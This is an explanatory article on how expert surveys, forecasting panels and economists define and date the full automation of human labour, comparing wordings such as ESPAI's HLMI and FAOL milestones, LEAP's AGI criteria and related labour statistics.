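# How forecasters, surveys and economists define the full automation of human labour

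## The choices inside a question about full automation

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), full automation of human labour is the point when machines can do all the work that people do, or have actually taken it over. Survey researchers ask AI experts when they expect it, forecasting platforms collect predictions on versions of it, and economists estimate how much present-day work machines could already do. The dates can lie decades apart, partly because of disagreement about technology and partly because "full automation" can refer to several events, each with its own date.

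"When could machines do every task?" and "When will most jobs be gone?" are different questions. The first is about what machines can do, whether or not employers buy them. The second is about how many people have work, which can be measured without knowing anything about the machines. Either event could happen first. Employers might cut more than half of their staff while machines still failed at a tenth of all tasks, or machines might become able to do every task while licensing laws, customers' preferences and slow purchasing kept most people in work for decades. A forecaster can therefore give 2040 for one question and 2070 for the other without contradiction, whichever has the earlier date.

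### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI, proposed in 2005 that the field replace the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine passes the Turing test if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human being. In the passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, a program passes the employment test when it can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's examples, which also appear in his 2008 lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, are 22 entries from an American list of more than 1,500 jobs. They include dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides as well as programmers, geographers and marriage counsellors, so the test covered physical and personal work from the start. Nilsson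 expected colleagues to call it far too difficult, and asked in reply what else human-level AI could mean, given that humans do all of those things.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted the proposal as a pragmatic goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* because they thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence was practically impossible. Unlike a single endpoint, a fraction can also measure progress long before machines can do everything.

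The fraction depends on whether job titles or workers are counted. Counting each job title once gives geographers as much weight as retail salespeople, while counting each worker once lets a few large occupations dominate and makes the weights shift as machines take over jobs. Nilsson was not entirely consistent about the unit either. The abstract that Adams and colleagues quote refers to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", whereas the test counts jobs. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the test covers only visible, paid jobs and leaves out the unpaid digital work that people do unnoticed. This is a good reason not to infer from a perfect score that machines no longer need people. It matters less for a forecast about employment, because official employment figures also leave out most unpaid work.

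### One occupation and its tasks

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a contract clause or lifting a patient. An occupation is a kind of job made up of many tasks that the same person does. Most attempts to count tasks or occupations in the United States start from O\*NET, a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, the database holds data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements.

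Paralegals, who assist lawyers, are on Nilsson's list. O\*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists twelve tasks for them. Several consist mainly of reading and writing: preparing affidavits, editing contracts and wills, searching public records, and analysing statutes and past decisions. Others involve people, places or objects. Paralegals meet clients, organise exhibits for trial, call witnesses to testify, arrange the delivery of subpoenas and draw up inventories of property for estate planning.

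If software could do ten of the twelve tasks to the required standard, but could not meet clients or call witnesses, 83% of the tasks would be automatable. The share of occupations automated would be zero, because a person would still have to do part of the job. The share of hours automated would depend on how long paralegals spend on the other two tasks. The number of workers replaced would depend on the law firms, which might dismiss most of the 366,200 paralegals listed in the profile for 2023, or keep them all and take on more cases.

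The word "job" makes these counts even less clear because it can mean an occupation, one person's post, or a job title such as "litigation paralegal". O\*NET's 923 occupations cover more than 55,000 job titles.

Knowing which of an occupation's tasks can be automated is not enough to predict what will happen to its jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. In 1985, both occupations contained many routine tasks of the kind that programmers can write down as rules, so a forecast based only on those tasks would have predicted the same outcome for both. Employment of accounting clerks then fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, as the work became more specialised and harder to get into, but inventory clerks did not follow the same pattern.

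Task lists also change. The August 2026 release described in O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) included new task ratings for 205 occupations and added emerging tasks for 49. "Every task" might mean every task on a list with a fixed date, or every task people are doing when full automation is judged, which changes whenever people find new things to do.

### Seven choices

Anyone who writes a question about full automation makes seven choices, knowingly or not. The table shows these choices for the two questions above, with each question read as literally as possible.

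| Choice | "When could machines do every task?" | "When will most jobs be gone?" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Task | Job: an occupation, a post or a job title |
| Scope | All work, physical work included | Presumably paid work; no country named |
| Share required | All | More than half |
| Human standard | Open: an average worker or the best one | None |
| Cost limit | None | None, though employers will apply their own |
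| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | The effect on employment, whatever its cause |
| What settles it | A judgement about capability | A count of jobs or of people in work |

The choice of tasks limits which jobs a result applies to. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluated AI output on labour-market tasks, filtered out tasks that a purely text-based model could not complete, such as producing video or even sending an email. A high score on the remaining tasks is a result about text work and has no direct bearing on roofing. Geography also matters. Where wages are low, a machine has to be cheaper before it undercuts workers, so a milestone should be reached later worldwide than in a rich country.

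Some work has value partly because a person does it. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run among published AI researchers since 2016, excludes this advantage. Its 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), told respondents to ignore aspects of occupations in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), the instructions for rating O\*NET tasks credit humans with any part of a task that the law reserves for them or that loses its value when AI does it. Jury service could therefore delay full automation forever under the 2025 paper's rule, but not under ESPAI's.

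If a definition requires all work to be automated, a single occupation that resists automation can delay the date indefinitely. Requiring "most" or "90%" avoids this, but the definition must then say what the share is measured against, and the choice of threshold has no obvious justification. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the usual procedure, in which analysts split a job into tasks and consider the whole occupation replaced once the share that software can do passes a "somewhat arbitrary" threshold.

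Nilsson's standard was that machines perform "acceptably". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a stricter standard from the 2016 round of ESPAI, in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to do every task better than human workers. The word "unaided" matters because most machines depend on people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a review that Gallup wrote for the agency, gives the example of a vending machine, which takes the order, processes the payment and dispenses the snack but does not refill or repair itself. Software also needs a rule about human help. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* does not count part of a task as independently completed if a person must substantially revise the AI's draft.

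Cost limits vary even more. Nilsson set none, so a machine that did every job at ten times the human wage would pass his test but not the ESPAI's, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Foresight Institute quotes, describes a more extreme case in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to subsist. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* requires that the gains justify the cost of deployment for the median employer.

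That last condition comes close to the line between feasibility and adoption. Work is feasible for AI if AI could do it to the stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption means that employers do use it. The ESPAI's instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption", but many economists include adoption in their definition of "automation". Gallup's review, following Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, defines it as the "development and adoption" of technologies that let capital replace labour in a range of tasks. An AI researcher and an economist can therefore agree on what AI can do and how widely employers use it, yet disagree about whether an occupation "has been automated".

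There also has to be a way to decide whether full automation has happened. This usually doesn't come up in surveys, because nobody goes back to score the answers. A forecasting platform needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, which may rely on an official statistic, a panel of judges or a test. A statistic leaves the least room for argument, but forecasters then end up predicting the statistic rather than full automation itself.

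### Four labour statistics

Four figures recur in such criteria. The definitions of the first three follow the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, and that of the fourth follows its *Estimating the US labor share*.

- The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) that has no job, is available for one and has recently looked, or is waiting for recall from a temporary layoff.
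- The labour force participation rate is the labour force as a percentage of the adult civilian population, which in the US means people aged 16 and over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.
- The employment-to-population ratio is the percentage of that same population that has work.
- The labour share is the percentage of economic output that goes to workers as compensation.

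Arithmetic links the first three, because the employment-to-population ratio equals the participation rate multiplied by one minus the unemployment rate. In November 2026 US participation stood at 61.8% and unemployment at 4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Multiplying 0.618 by 0.96 gives 59.3%, the ratio that Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows for that month. If half of all employed people lost their work and the population stayed the same size, the ratio would fall to about 30%. The unemployment rate could take almost any value, since it doesn't count people who stop looking for work. This happened on a tiny scale in November. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that unemployment fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000.

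None of the three reflects hours well. A person who does one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed, so cutting a worker's week from forty hours to one would not change the ratio.

The labour share is sensitive to pay as well as headcount, but its level depends on the series. For the second quarter of 2026, *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, gives 53% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, which covers nonfarm business. It puts employees' compensation at 50.4% of gross domestic income, and at 68.3% of income net of depreciation and taxes. A question about whether labour's share will fall below half needs to name the series.

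### A date as a spread of probability

Forecasters rarely know the year in which an event will happen, so careful ones give a probability distribution over years. They divide 100% among the years in which it might happen and reserve some for the possibility that it never does. Adding up the probabilities from the present through a given year gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year in which this running total reaches 50%.

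The median year need not be the single most likely one, and it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread on either side. In the 2016 ESPAI, the researchers' averaged answers for the full automation of labour (FAOL), the milestone worded in occupations, reached 50% only after 122 years, in about 2138. The same answers gave a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years, which is a substantial risk for an event of this size. The other half of the probability lay beyond 2138, and the median would be the same whether all of that half fell in 2139 or on "never". If a forecaster gives "never" more than 50%, there is no median year.

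A forecaster's probability distributions for two events can be checked against each other when one event requires the other. If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they can also do every task, so the first event cannot be more probable than the second by any given year. A forecaster who gives the first event an earlier median has made a mistake. This check doesn't work for "every task" and "most jobs gone", because neither event requires the other.

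## How expert surveys have worded the milestone

The oldest surveys of AI experts asked about intelligence without specifying what it would mean for jobs. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists about computers with "intelligence at adult human level". Participants at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% answered "never". AI Impacts notes in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that it is unclear whether a "human-level" machine must also work as cheaply as a human.

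In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could handle "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They thought the notion of "human-level intelligence" was elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They also avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people would associate them with one camp. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed 170 people, including philosophers of AI, members of the Greek AI association and 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

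One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

Walsh used the same definition in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), but he surveyed other people and got very different dates. The median year for an even chance was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's date was early because their largest group, 72 people, came from conferences on AGI. That can be only part of the reason, since the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 2050.

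Walsh also avoided the word "most" by listing 70 occupations and asking which were at risk of automation within two decades. AI experts picked 31 on average, robotics experts 29 and the readers 36.5. People who expected high-level machine intelligence sooner tended to pick more occupations, so their answers to the vague question and the concrete one were at least roughly consistent.

### The later definitions

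ESPAI kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but changed its definition. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organisers did this partly because they feared that people had taken the old definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. Under the new one, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition also excludes human advantages and requires respondents to consider feasibility.

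ESPAI's other milestone, FAOL, applies the same conditions to occupations. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The definition quoted in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* requires only that such machines "could be built", so they need not exist yet. In 2023 researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and FAOL an even chance only by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost equivalent.

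The HLMI question also has respondents assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Müller and Bostrom had used this condition earlier, but the FAOL question lacks it. Under the condition, a forecaster who expects a war to halt research for twenty years should leave those years out. It is unclear whether a legal ban on AI research would count as such a disruption.

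According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tested its questions by having trial respondents think aloud while they answered. It has kept the wording almost identical since 2016, so answers from different years are comparable, but anything unclear in the 2016 wording is still unclear.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used percentages instead of "most" and "every". In the summer of 2018 they collected 164 complete responses from people attending three AI conferences. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human. The researchers defined "human tasks" as all the different tasks that people currently do for pay.

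A year later, Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a softer wording in *Forecasting AI Progress*, "every or almost every" current task. AI Impacts lists 296 respondents, all of whom had published at leading machine learning conferences, and gives 2059 as the year for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

The most detailed definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasting). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost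 no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The panel decides by majority whether such a system exists.

| Clause | Müller and Bostrom; Walsh | ESPAI | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Profession | Task (HLMI) or occupation (FAOL) | Task | Task within an occupation |
| Share required | "Most" | All | 50%, 90% or 99% | 90% in every primarily non-physical occupation |
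| Human standard | At least as good as a typical human | Better than human workers | At least as good as a typical human | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |
| Date of the work or standard | None | None | Paid tasks of 2018 | Human performance of 2025 |
| Human help | No rule | None allowed | No rule | No rule |
| Cost limit | None | Below the cost of human workers | None | Five times the cost of human labour |
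| Advantage of being human | No rule | Ignored | No rule | No rule |
| State of the technology | Exists | Feasible | Feasible | Commercially available |

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026), a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, narrowed the question to respondents' own jobs, asking whether AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected this, compared with 5% of US workers.

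This wording has the advantage that people know their own work better than they know the whole economy. But "my current work" means different things to a programmer and a nurse, so the two groups were partly answering different questions. They also disagree about AI itself, with 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

### What nine percentage points cost

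Comparing different surveys is a poor way to find out how much a clause in the milestone's definition affects forecasts. Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 for machines that match a typical human in most professions. ESPAI's 2016 respondents also gave 2061 for a far more demanding milestone, though AI Impacts combined their answers differently. Asking the same people about several wordings, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did, is a better test.

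Their median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and could do 40% after five years and 60% after ten. The table gives the median number of years from 2018 until each scenario had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The last column shows how many respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers treated as "never".

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | "Never" |
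|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 8 |
| 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| 99% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% of tasks moved the date for an even chance 15 years later, from 2028 to 2043. Raising it to 99% added another 25 years, moving the date to 2068. All 15 people who answered "never" for any scenario did so for the 99% scenarios, but only six did so for the plain 90% scenario.

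These forecasts are now outdated, but the gaps between the dates still show how much later respondents' answers became when the last few tasks were included. The gaps may somewhat overstate this effect, because respondents could see the threshold rise from page to page and may have felt that they ought to give a later date each time.

In the table's plain scenarios, many specialised systems could reach the threshold together. The median forecast for a single broadly capable system was 7.5 years later at the 90% threshold. At 99% the medians were equal, perhaps because respondents thought that only a general system would get that far, or because they favoured fifty as a round number. When the researchers combined the respondents' full probability distributions, the forecast for the single system was later at 99% too, by about six years.

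AI Impacts lists the survey in a single row, which gives 2074 as the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving. That year matches the combined forecast for the hardest scenario, in which a single system does 99% of tasks. The combined forecast for any number of systems doing 90% of tasks was 2043. A reader of the list would take a 31-year gap as disagreement among experts, although the same people gave both answers.

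A few percentage points can matter so much partly because O\*NET lists only about 20 tasks per occupation. If machines could do 90% of its roughly 19,000 tasks, 1,900 would remain. If those were spread evenly, each occupation would have two left, and machines could not fully take over any occupation. At 99%, 190 tasks would remain. Even if each belonged to a different occupation, machines could fully take over about four fifths of all occupations.

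The 1,900 tasks could also be concentrated in some 90 occupations, leaving those occupations untouched by machines. LEAP's definition rules this out for non-physical work by requiring machines to reach 90% of the tasks within each occupation, which keeps some of the strictness of "every". If AI could do only 85% of an actuary's tasks but 99% of those in every other office job, the milestone would not have arrived. Zhang and colleagues' definition uses the phrase "almost every", which could mean 90% to one respondent and 99% to another.

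### The last human

One remaining worker is enough to prevent full automation, just as one remaining occupation is. A taxi company might replace 10,000 drivers with driverless cars and employ remote supervisors to help when a car gets stuck. It would need fewer supervisors as the cars improved. With one left, the driving would be 99.99% automated by headcount, but still not fully automated.

The company has little reason to let the last supervisor go. If the fleet earns $500 million a year and the supervisor costs $100,000, the job pays for itself by preventing losses of just 0.02% of revenue. If the fleet doubles in size, that falls to 0.01%. A tiny human improvement is worth more as machines do more work, so the last human could stay forever, and we would learn very little about the cars from a forecast of when the supervisor will leave.

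Asking about feasibility removes part of the problem. If another machine could supervise the fleet better and more cheaply, the company's decision to keep a person would be a matter of adoption and would not delay HLMI. But if the supervisor notices things that no machine does, a human is still better at one task, and the cars are not "unaided". HLMI would not yet have been reached, even if this were the only such task.

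A lower threshold also avoids this problem, as does asking for a quantity with no endpoint, such as the hours of human work per million kilometres driven. In either case, the answer barely changes when the last supervisor leaves.

### Typical people and top professionals

Taken literally, Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" standard is very low for skilled professions. A typical human cannot remove an appendix, so a machine could meet the standard for surgery without being able to remove one either. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, but the wording allows both readings, as does "typical human" in the 2018 survey.

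ESPAI's "human workers" are people who do the work, which rules out the first reading, but it remains unclear whether machines must beat the average worker or the best one. ESPAI is more precise about some narrower tasks, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A robot must fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, but in a five-kilometre race it must beat the fastest human runners. For translation, the standard is someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. HLMI covers all of these activities and more, but its definition doesn't specify which kind of person sets the standard.

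LEAP sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of workers. Compared with a median threshold, this should delay the milestone more in jobs where workers' performance varies more. Where nearly everyone does the job equally well, a system that matches the median worker is already close to the 90th percentile. In mathematical research, the gap between the two is presumably much larger.

The change from "at least as well" to "better" matters too. A machine can't be more accurate than a clerk who copies every figure correctly, only faster or cheaper. If "better" meant "more accurate", HLMI could never arrive. Respondents probably don't read it that way, but the definition relies on them to interpret it sensibly.

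### Today's tasks and tomorrow's

A fixed list of tasks and an open one can give different dates for full automation even if machines improve at the same pace. Suppose that by 2043 AI can do everything people did for pay in 2018, but half of all workers have moved into kinds of work that did not exist in 2018. Automation would be complete under the fixed list used by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. ESPAI's "every task" does not specify a year. If it includes whatever people are doing at the time, AI must also be able to do the new work, which could delay the milestone but not bring it forward.

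The fixed list is easier to check and, at least in principle, gives all respondents the same target, but it becomes less relevant to employment as the years pass. The open list stays relevant, but forecasters then have to guess what new work people will invent as well as what machines will be able to do.

LEAP's reference to 2025 fixes the level of human performance used for comparison. Lawyers in 2035 will probably do better work than lawyers in 2025 because they will have better software. Without a fixed year, an AI system might have to outperform professionals who were using AI, and each improvement in AI would also raise the standard. ESPAI does not specify whether its "human workers" have AI tools.

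### "Unaided" and "more cheaply"

The word "unaided" matters most when the threshold is below 100%. If machines can do every task, they can also do the checking, repairing and supervising, so they need no human help. If the threshold is 90%, the remaining 10% of tasks might consist of that help. Neither the 2018 survey nor LEAP has an explicit rule about human help, although LEAP's requirement that a system "outperform" professionals suggests that it works alone.

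If a task costs $100 in human labour, ESPAI's definition of HLMI requires a machine to do it for less than $100, while LEAP's definition allows up to $500. Müller and Bostrom set no limit, nor do Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A system that did the task for $300 could therefore meet LEAP's definition but find few buyers, unless it was much faster or better than a person. LEAP also counts only inference cost, the cost of running a finished model, and excludes what an employer spends on installing the system and checking its work. ESPAI does not specify which costs to include.

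"Better and more cheaply" requires a machine to meet both conditions. A machine that did a $100 task slightly worse for $1 would not qualify, although many employers would use it. Machines could therefore replace large numbers of workers before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. Dropping the cost condition would bring the date forward or leave it unchanged, but it would also weaken the link between the milestone and what employers would want to buy.

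### Work in which being human is the advantage

ESPAI tells respondents to ignore aspects of work in which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", so jury service cannot delay HLMI. The limits of this exclusion are less clear. Some parents want a human teacher for their child, some patients want a human to tell them bad news, and concertgoers may pay to see a person sing. If all of these count as intrinsic advantages, respondents should ignore much of teaching, care and entertainment, and HLMI comes sooner. A stricter respondent might exclude very little, on the grounds that such preferences could fade as people get used to machines. Even the jury example is debatable, since a parliament could change the rule that jurors must be human.

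ESPAI excludes only "aspects" of the work, which makes its milestone much more demanding than if it left out whole occupations such as nursing. A machine nurse would not have to provide whatever comfort patients take from having a human nurse, but it would still have to lift them, give them their medicine and notice when they got worse.

Among the other definitions, "most professions" can be met even if some work requires humans. The 99% threshold allows for much less such work, so anyone who believes that more than 1% of paid tasks need a human being as such should answer "never", which may explain some of the 15 respondents who did. Under LEAP's definition, humans can still do 10% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation. That may be enough for an accountant who has to sign documents in person, but it may not be for a member of parliament, because the law reserves voting, and much of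 the rest of the job, for people.

### LEAP's two descriptions

The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post gives a detailed definition of its AGI milestone. A footnote to the phrase "AGI timelines" describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

The footnote sets a higher human standard, the best performer rather than someone at the 90th percentile, but it is looser in other respects. It has no cost limit or reference to 2025, and it does not require the system to succeed in every occupation. A system that beat the best people at 95% of all non-physical tasks, but cost fifty times as much as they do, would therefore satisfy the footnote but not the main text. The reverse is true of a cheap system that outperformed nine out of ten professionals at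 everything, but never the best.

Neither milestone implies the other, so either could come first. The main text presents its two criteria as the definition behind the question, and anyone who quotes LEAP's forecasts should include those criteria.

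## Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get different dates

In every published round of ESPAI, researchers predicted that the milestone worded in terms of occupations (FAOL) would come roughly seventy to a hundred years after the one worded in terms of tasks (HLMI). The table gives the years by which their combined forecasts give each milestone a 10% and a 50% chance, from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

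| Round | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | Responses (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

The article's text gives the first FAOL date as 2136 instead of 2138, but 2138 matches the 122 years the organisers reported at the time. The 2016 counts include all responses, while the later counts include only valid ones.

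The 2023 gap is much smaller in years at the 10% level than at the 50% level, but about the same in proportion. Counting from 2023, the wait for a 10% chance was 4 years for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, so the occupation wording made it 3.5 times as long. The wait for a 50% chance was 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, which is almost four times as long.

The two dates do not always move together. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 26 years later. Some of that movement may be noise, as there were only 97 and 202 responses.

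AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". It does not appear to have published them as of December 2026, so the dates from the 2023 round are still the most recent. Those dates are old for AI forecasts, but the difference between them still needs explaining.

### Two branches of one survey

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so no respondent gave both dates. Software assigned the questions at random, which means the two groups should have held similar views about AI beforehand. A difference this large, three times in a row, must come from what the groups read rather than who was in them.

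The 2016 answers support this. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169. Both groups expected FAOL much later than HLMI, although their dates differed widely.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the groups read quite different things. People in the task branch read the definition of HLMI and then the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and they gave their forecast immediately afterwards.

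People in the occupation branch had more to do before they forecast FAOL. They read what it means for an occupation to be fully automatable, then gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Next they named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that too. They then read the definition of FAOL and forecast it. The questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022) has the same order, and the organisers kept it in 2023.

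Within each branch, half of the respondents answered fixed-probabilities questions, which name a probability and ask for the number of years until it is reached. The others answered fixed-years questions, which name a date and ask for the probability. The organisers made a mistake in the fixed-years questions in 2016 and kept it for consistency: the longest period was 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. The gap is just as clear among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions and never saw those periods, so the mistake cannot be its source. In 2016 their median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. These are plain medians, so the method of combining forecasts did not create the gap either.

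### Is the gap a contradiction?

The argument that the two dates are inconsistent starts from the fact that occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Full automation of labour (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It might arrive slightly earlier, because its definition requires only that suitable machines could be built. If the two groups of respondents held the same views, the average probability given for FAOL by any year should be at least as high as that for HLMI, but the survey found the reverse.

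One reply is that an occupation is more than a list of tasks. A machine might do each of a paralegal's twelve listed tasks when someone assigns it with clear instructions, yet be unable to decide which one a case needs next or keep track of the case for two years. But paralegals are also paid to decide what to do next, and "every task" is not limited to listed tasks. The reply therefore holds only if respondents took "task" to mean a short, well-specified piece of work. AI researchers may well have done so, since in their field a task is usually a defined problem on which they can score a system.

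A narrower explanation is that machines could be cheaper than people at every separate task but not at the whole occupation. Suppose a nurse changes a patient's dressing and checks for signs of confusion in one visit, at a cost of $10. On separate visits, each task would cost $8. A machine that did either task for $6 would be cheaper at each, but if it could not combine them, the pair would cost $12 and the nurse would still be cheaper. This exception disappears if the combined visit counts as a task, or if the machine's price falls below $5 per task. It seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap between the two dates.

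The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the gap surprising, since achieving HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to mean that it is close, and says, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." If the two questions are about the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how the question is presented. If respondents took them to be about different events, both dates could be sincere and consistent. Pooling the two sets of answers into one forecast, as a later reanalysis of the 2023 data does, treats them as estimates of the same thing.

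### The dates for single occupations

The answers to the questions that come before FAOL show where the dates begin to diverge. The table gives the median answers from 2016, as published by AI Impacts. The first three columns of figures come from people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, and the last two from people who answered fixed-years questions.

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
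|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| Self-chosen last occupation | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Three of the four named occupations fit the HLMI date. Machines that can do every task can drive trucks, sell goods and perform surgery, so those occupations should become automatable before HLMI or at the same time, and their 50% dates are earlier. AI research does not fit, because respondents put its 50% date 50 years away, ten years later than the other branch's date for every task, including AI research. The mismatch is larger in the fixed-years answers, where respondents gave AI research a 10% chance within 50 years and HLMI a 30%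 chance within 40.

When the organisers combined the full distributions, the gap between the forecasts for automating AI research and for HLMI grew. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives regional estimates for AI research that range from 80 years among respondents educated in Europe to 124 among those educated in North America. The regional groups were small, but even the lowest estimate was 35 years later than the combined HLMI forecast for all regions, which was 45 years.

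By 2023 surgeons no longer fitted either, because the HLMI date had moved 14 years closer since 2016 while the date for surgeons had moved further away. A chart in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* orders the milestones by their 50% dates. Retail salespeople and truck drivers come before HLMI, surgeons come after it, and AI researchers come after surgeons. Truck drivers are between two tasks that respondents expected in about twelve years, or around 2035.

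So the contradiction already appears when respondents consider one difficult occupation. It does not depend on the word "all", and little about their FAOL answers remains to be explained. In 2016 the median forecast was 100 years for the occupation that respondents themselves named as the last to be automated, and 90 years for FAOL. Full automation cannot come before that last occupation is automated, so a respondent who has just written "100 years" for it has more or less committed to a date for FAOL.

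The fixed-probabilities answers changed in the same pattern between 2022 and 2023. On averages that leave out the most extreme responses, the wait for a 50% chance of FAOL shortened by about 38 years, compared with 32 for the last occupation and 22 for AI researchers. The wait for HLMI shortened by 12 years, for surgeons by 6, and for truck drivers hardly at all. The margins of error are wide (13 to 62 years for FAOL), but FAOL seems to move with the hardest occupation that respondents can think of. An explanation of the gap therefore has to explain why respondents give that occupation such a late date.

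### Which occupations respondents put last

In 2023 the organisers sorted the occupations that respondents expected to be automated last into O\*NET's broad categories. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technical healthcare workers with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39.

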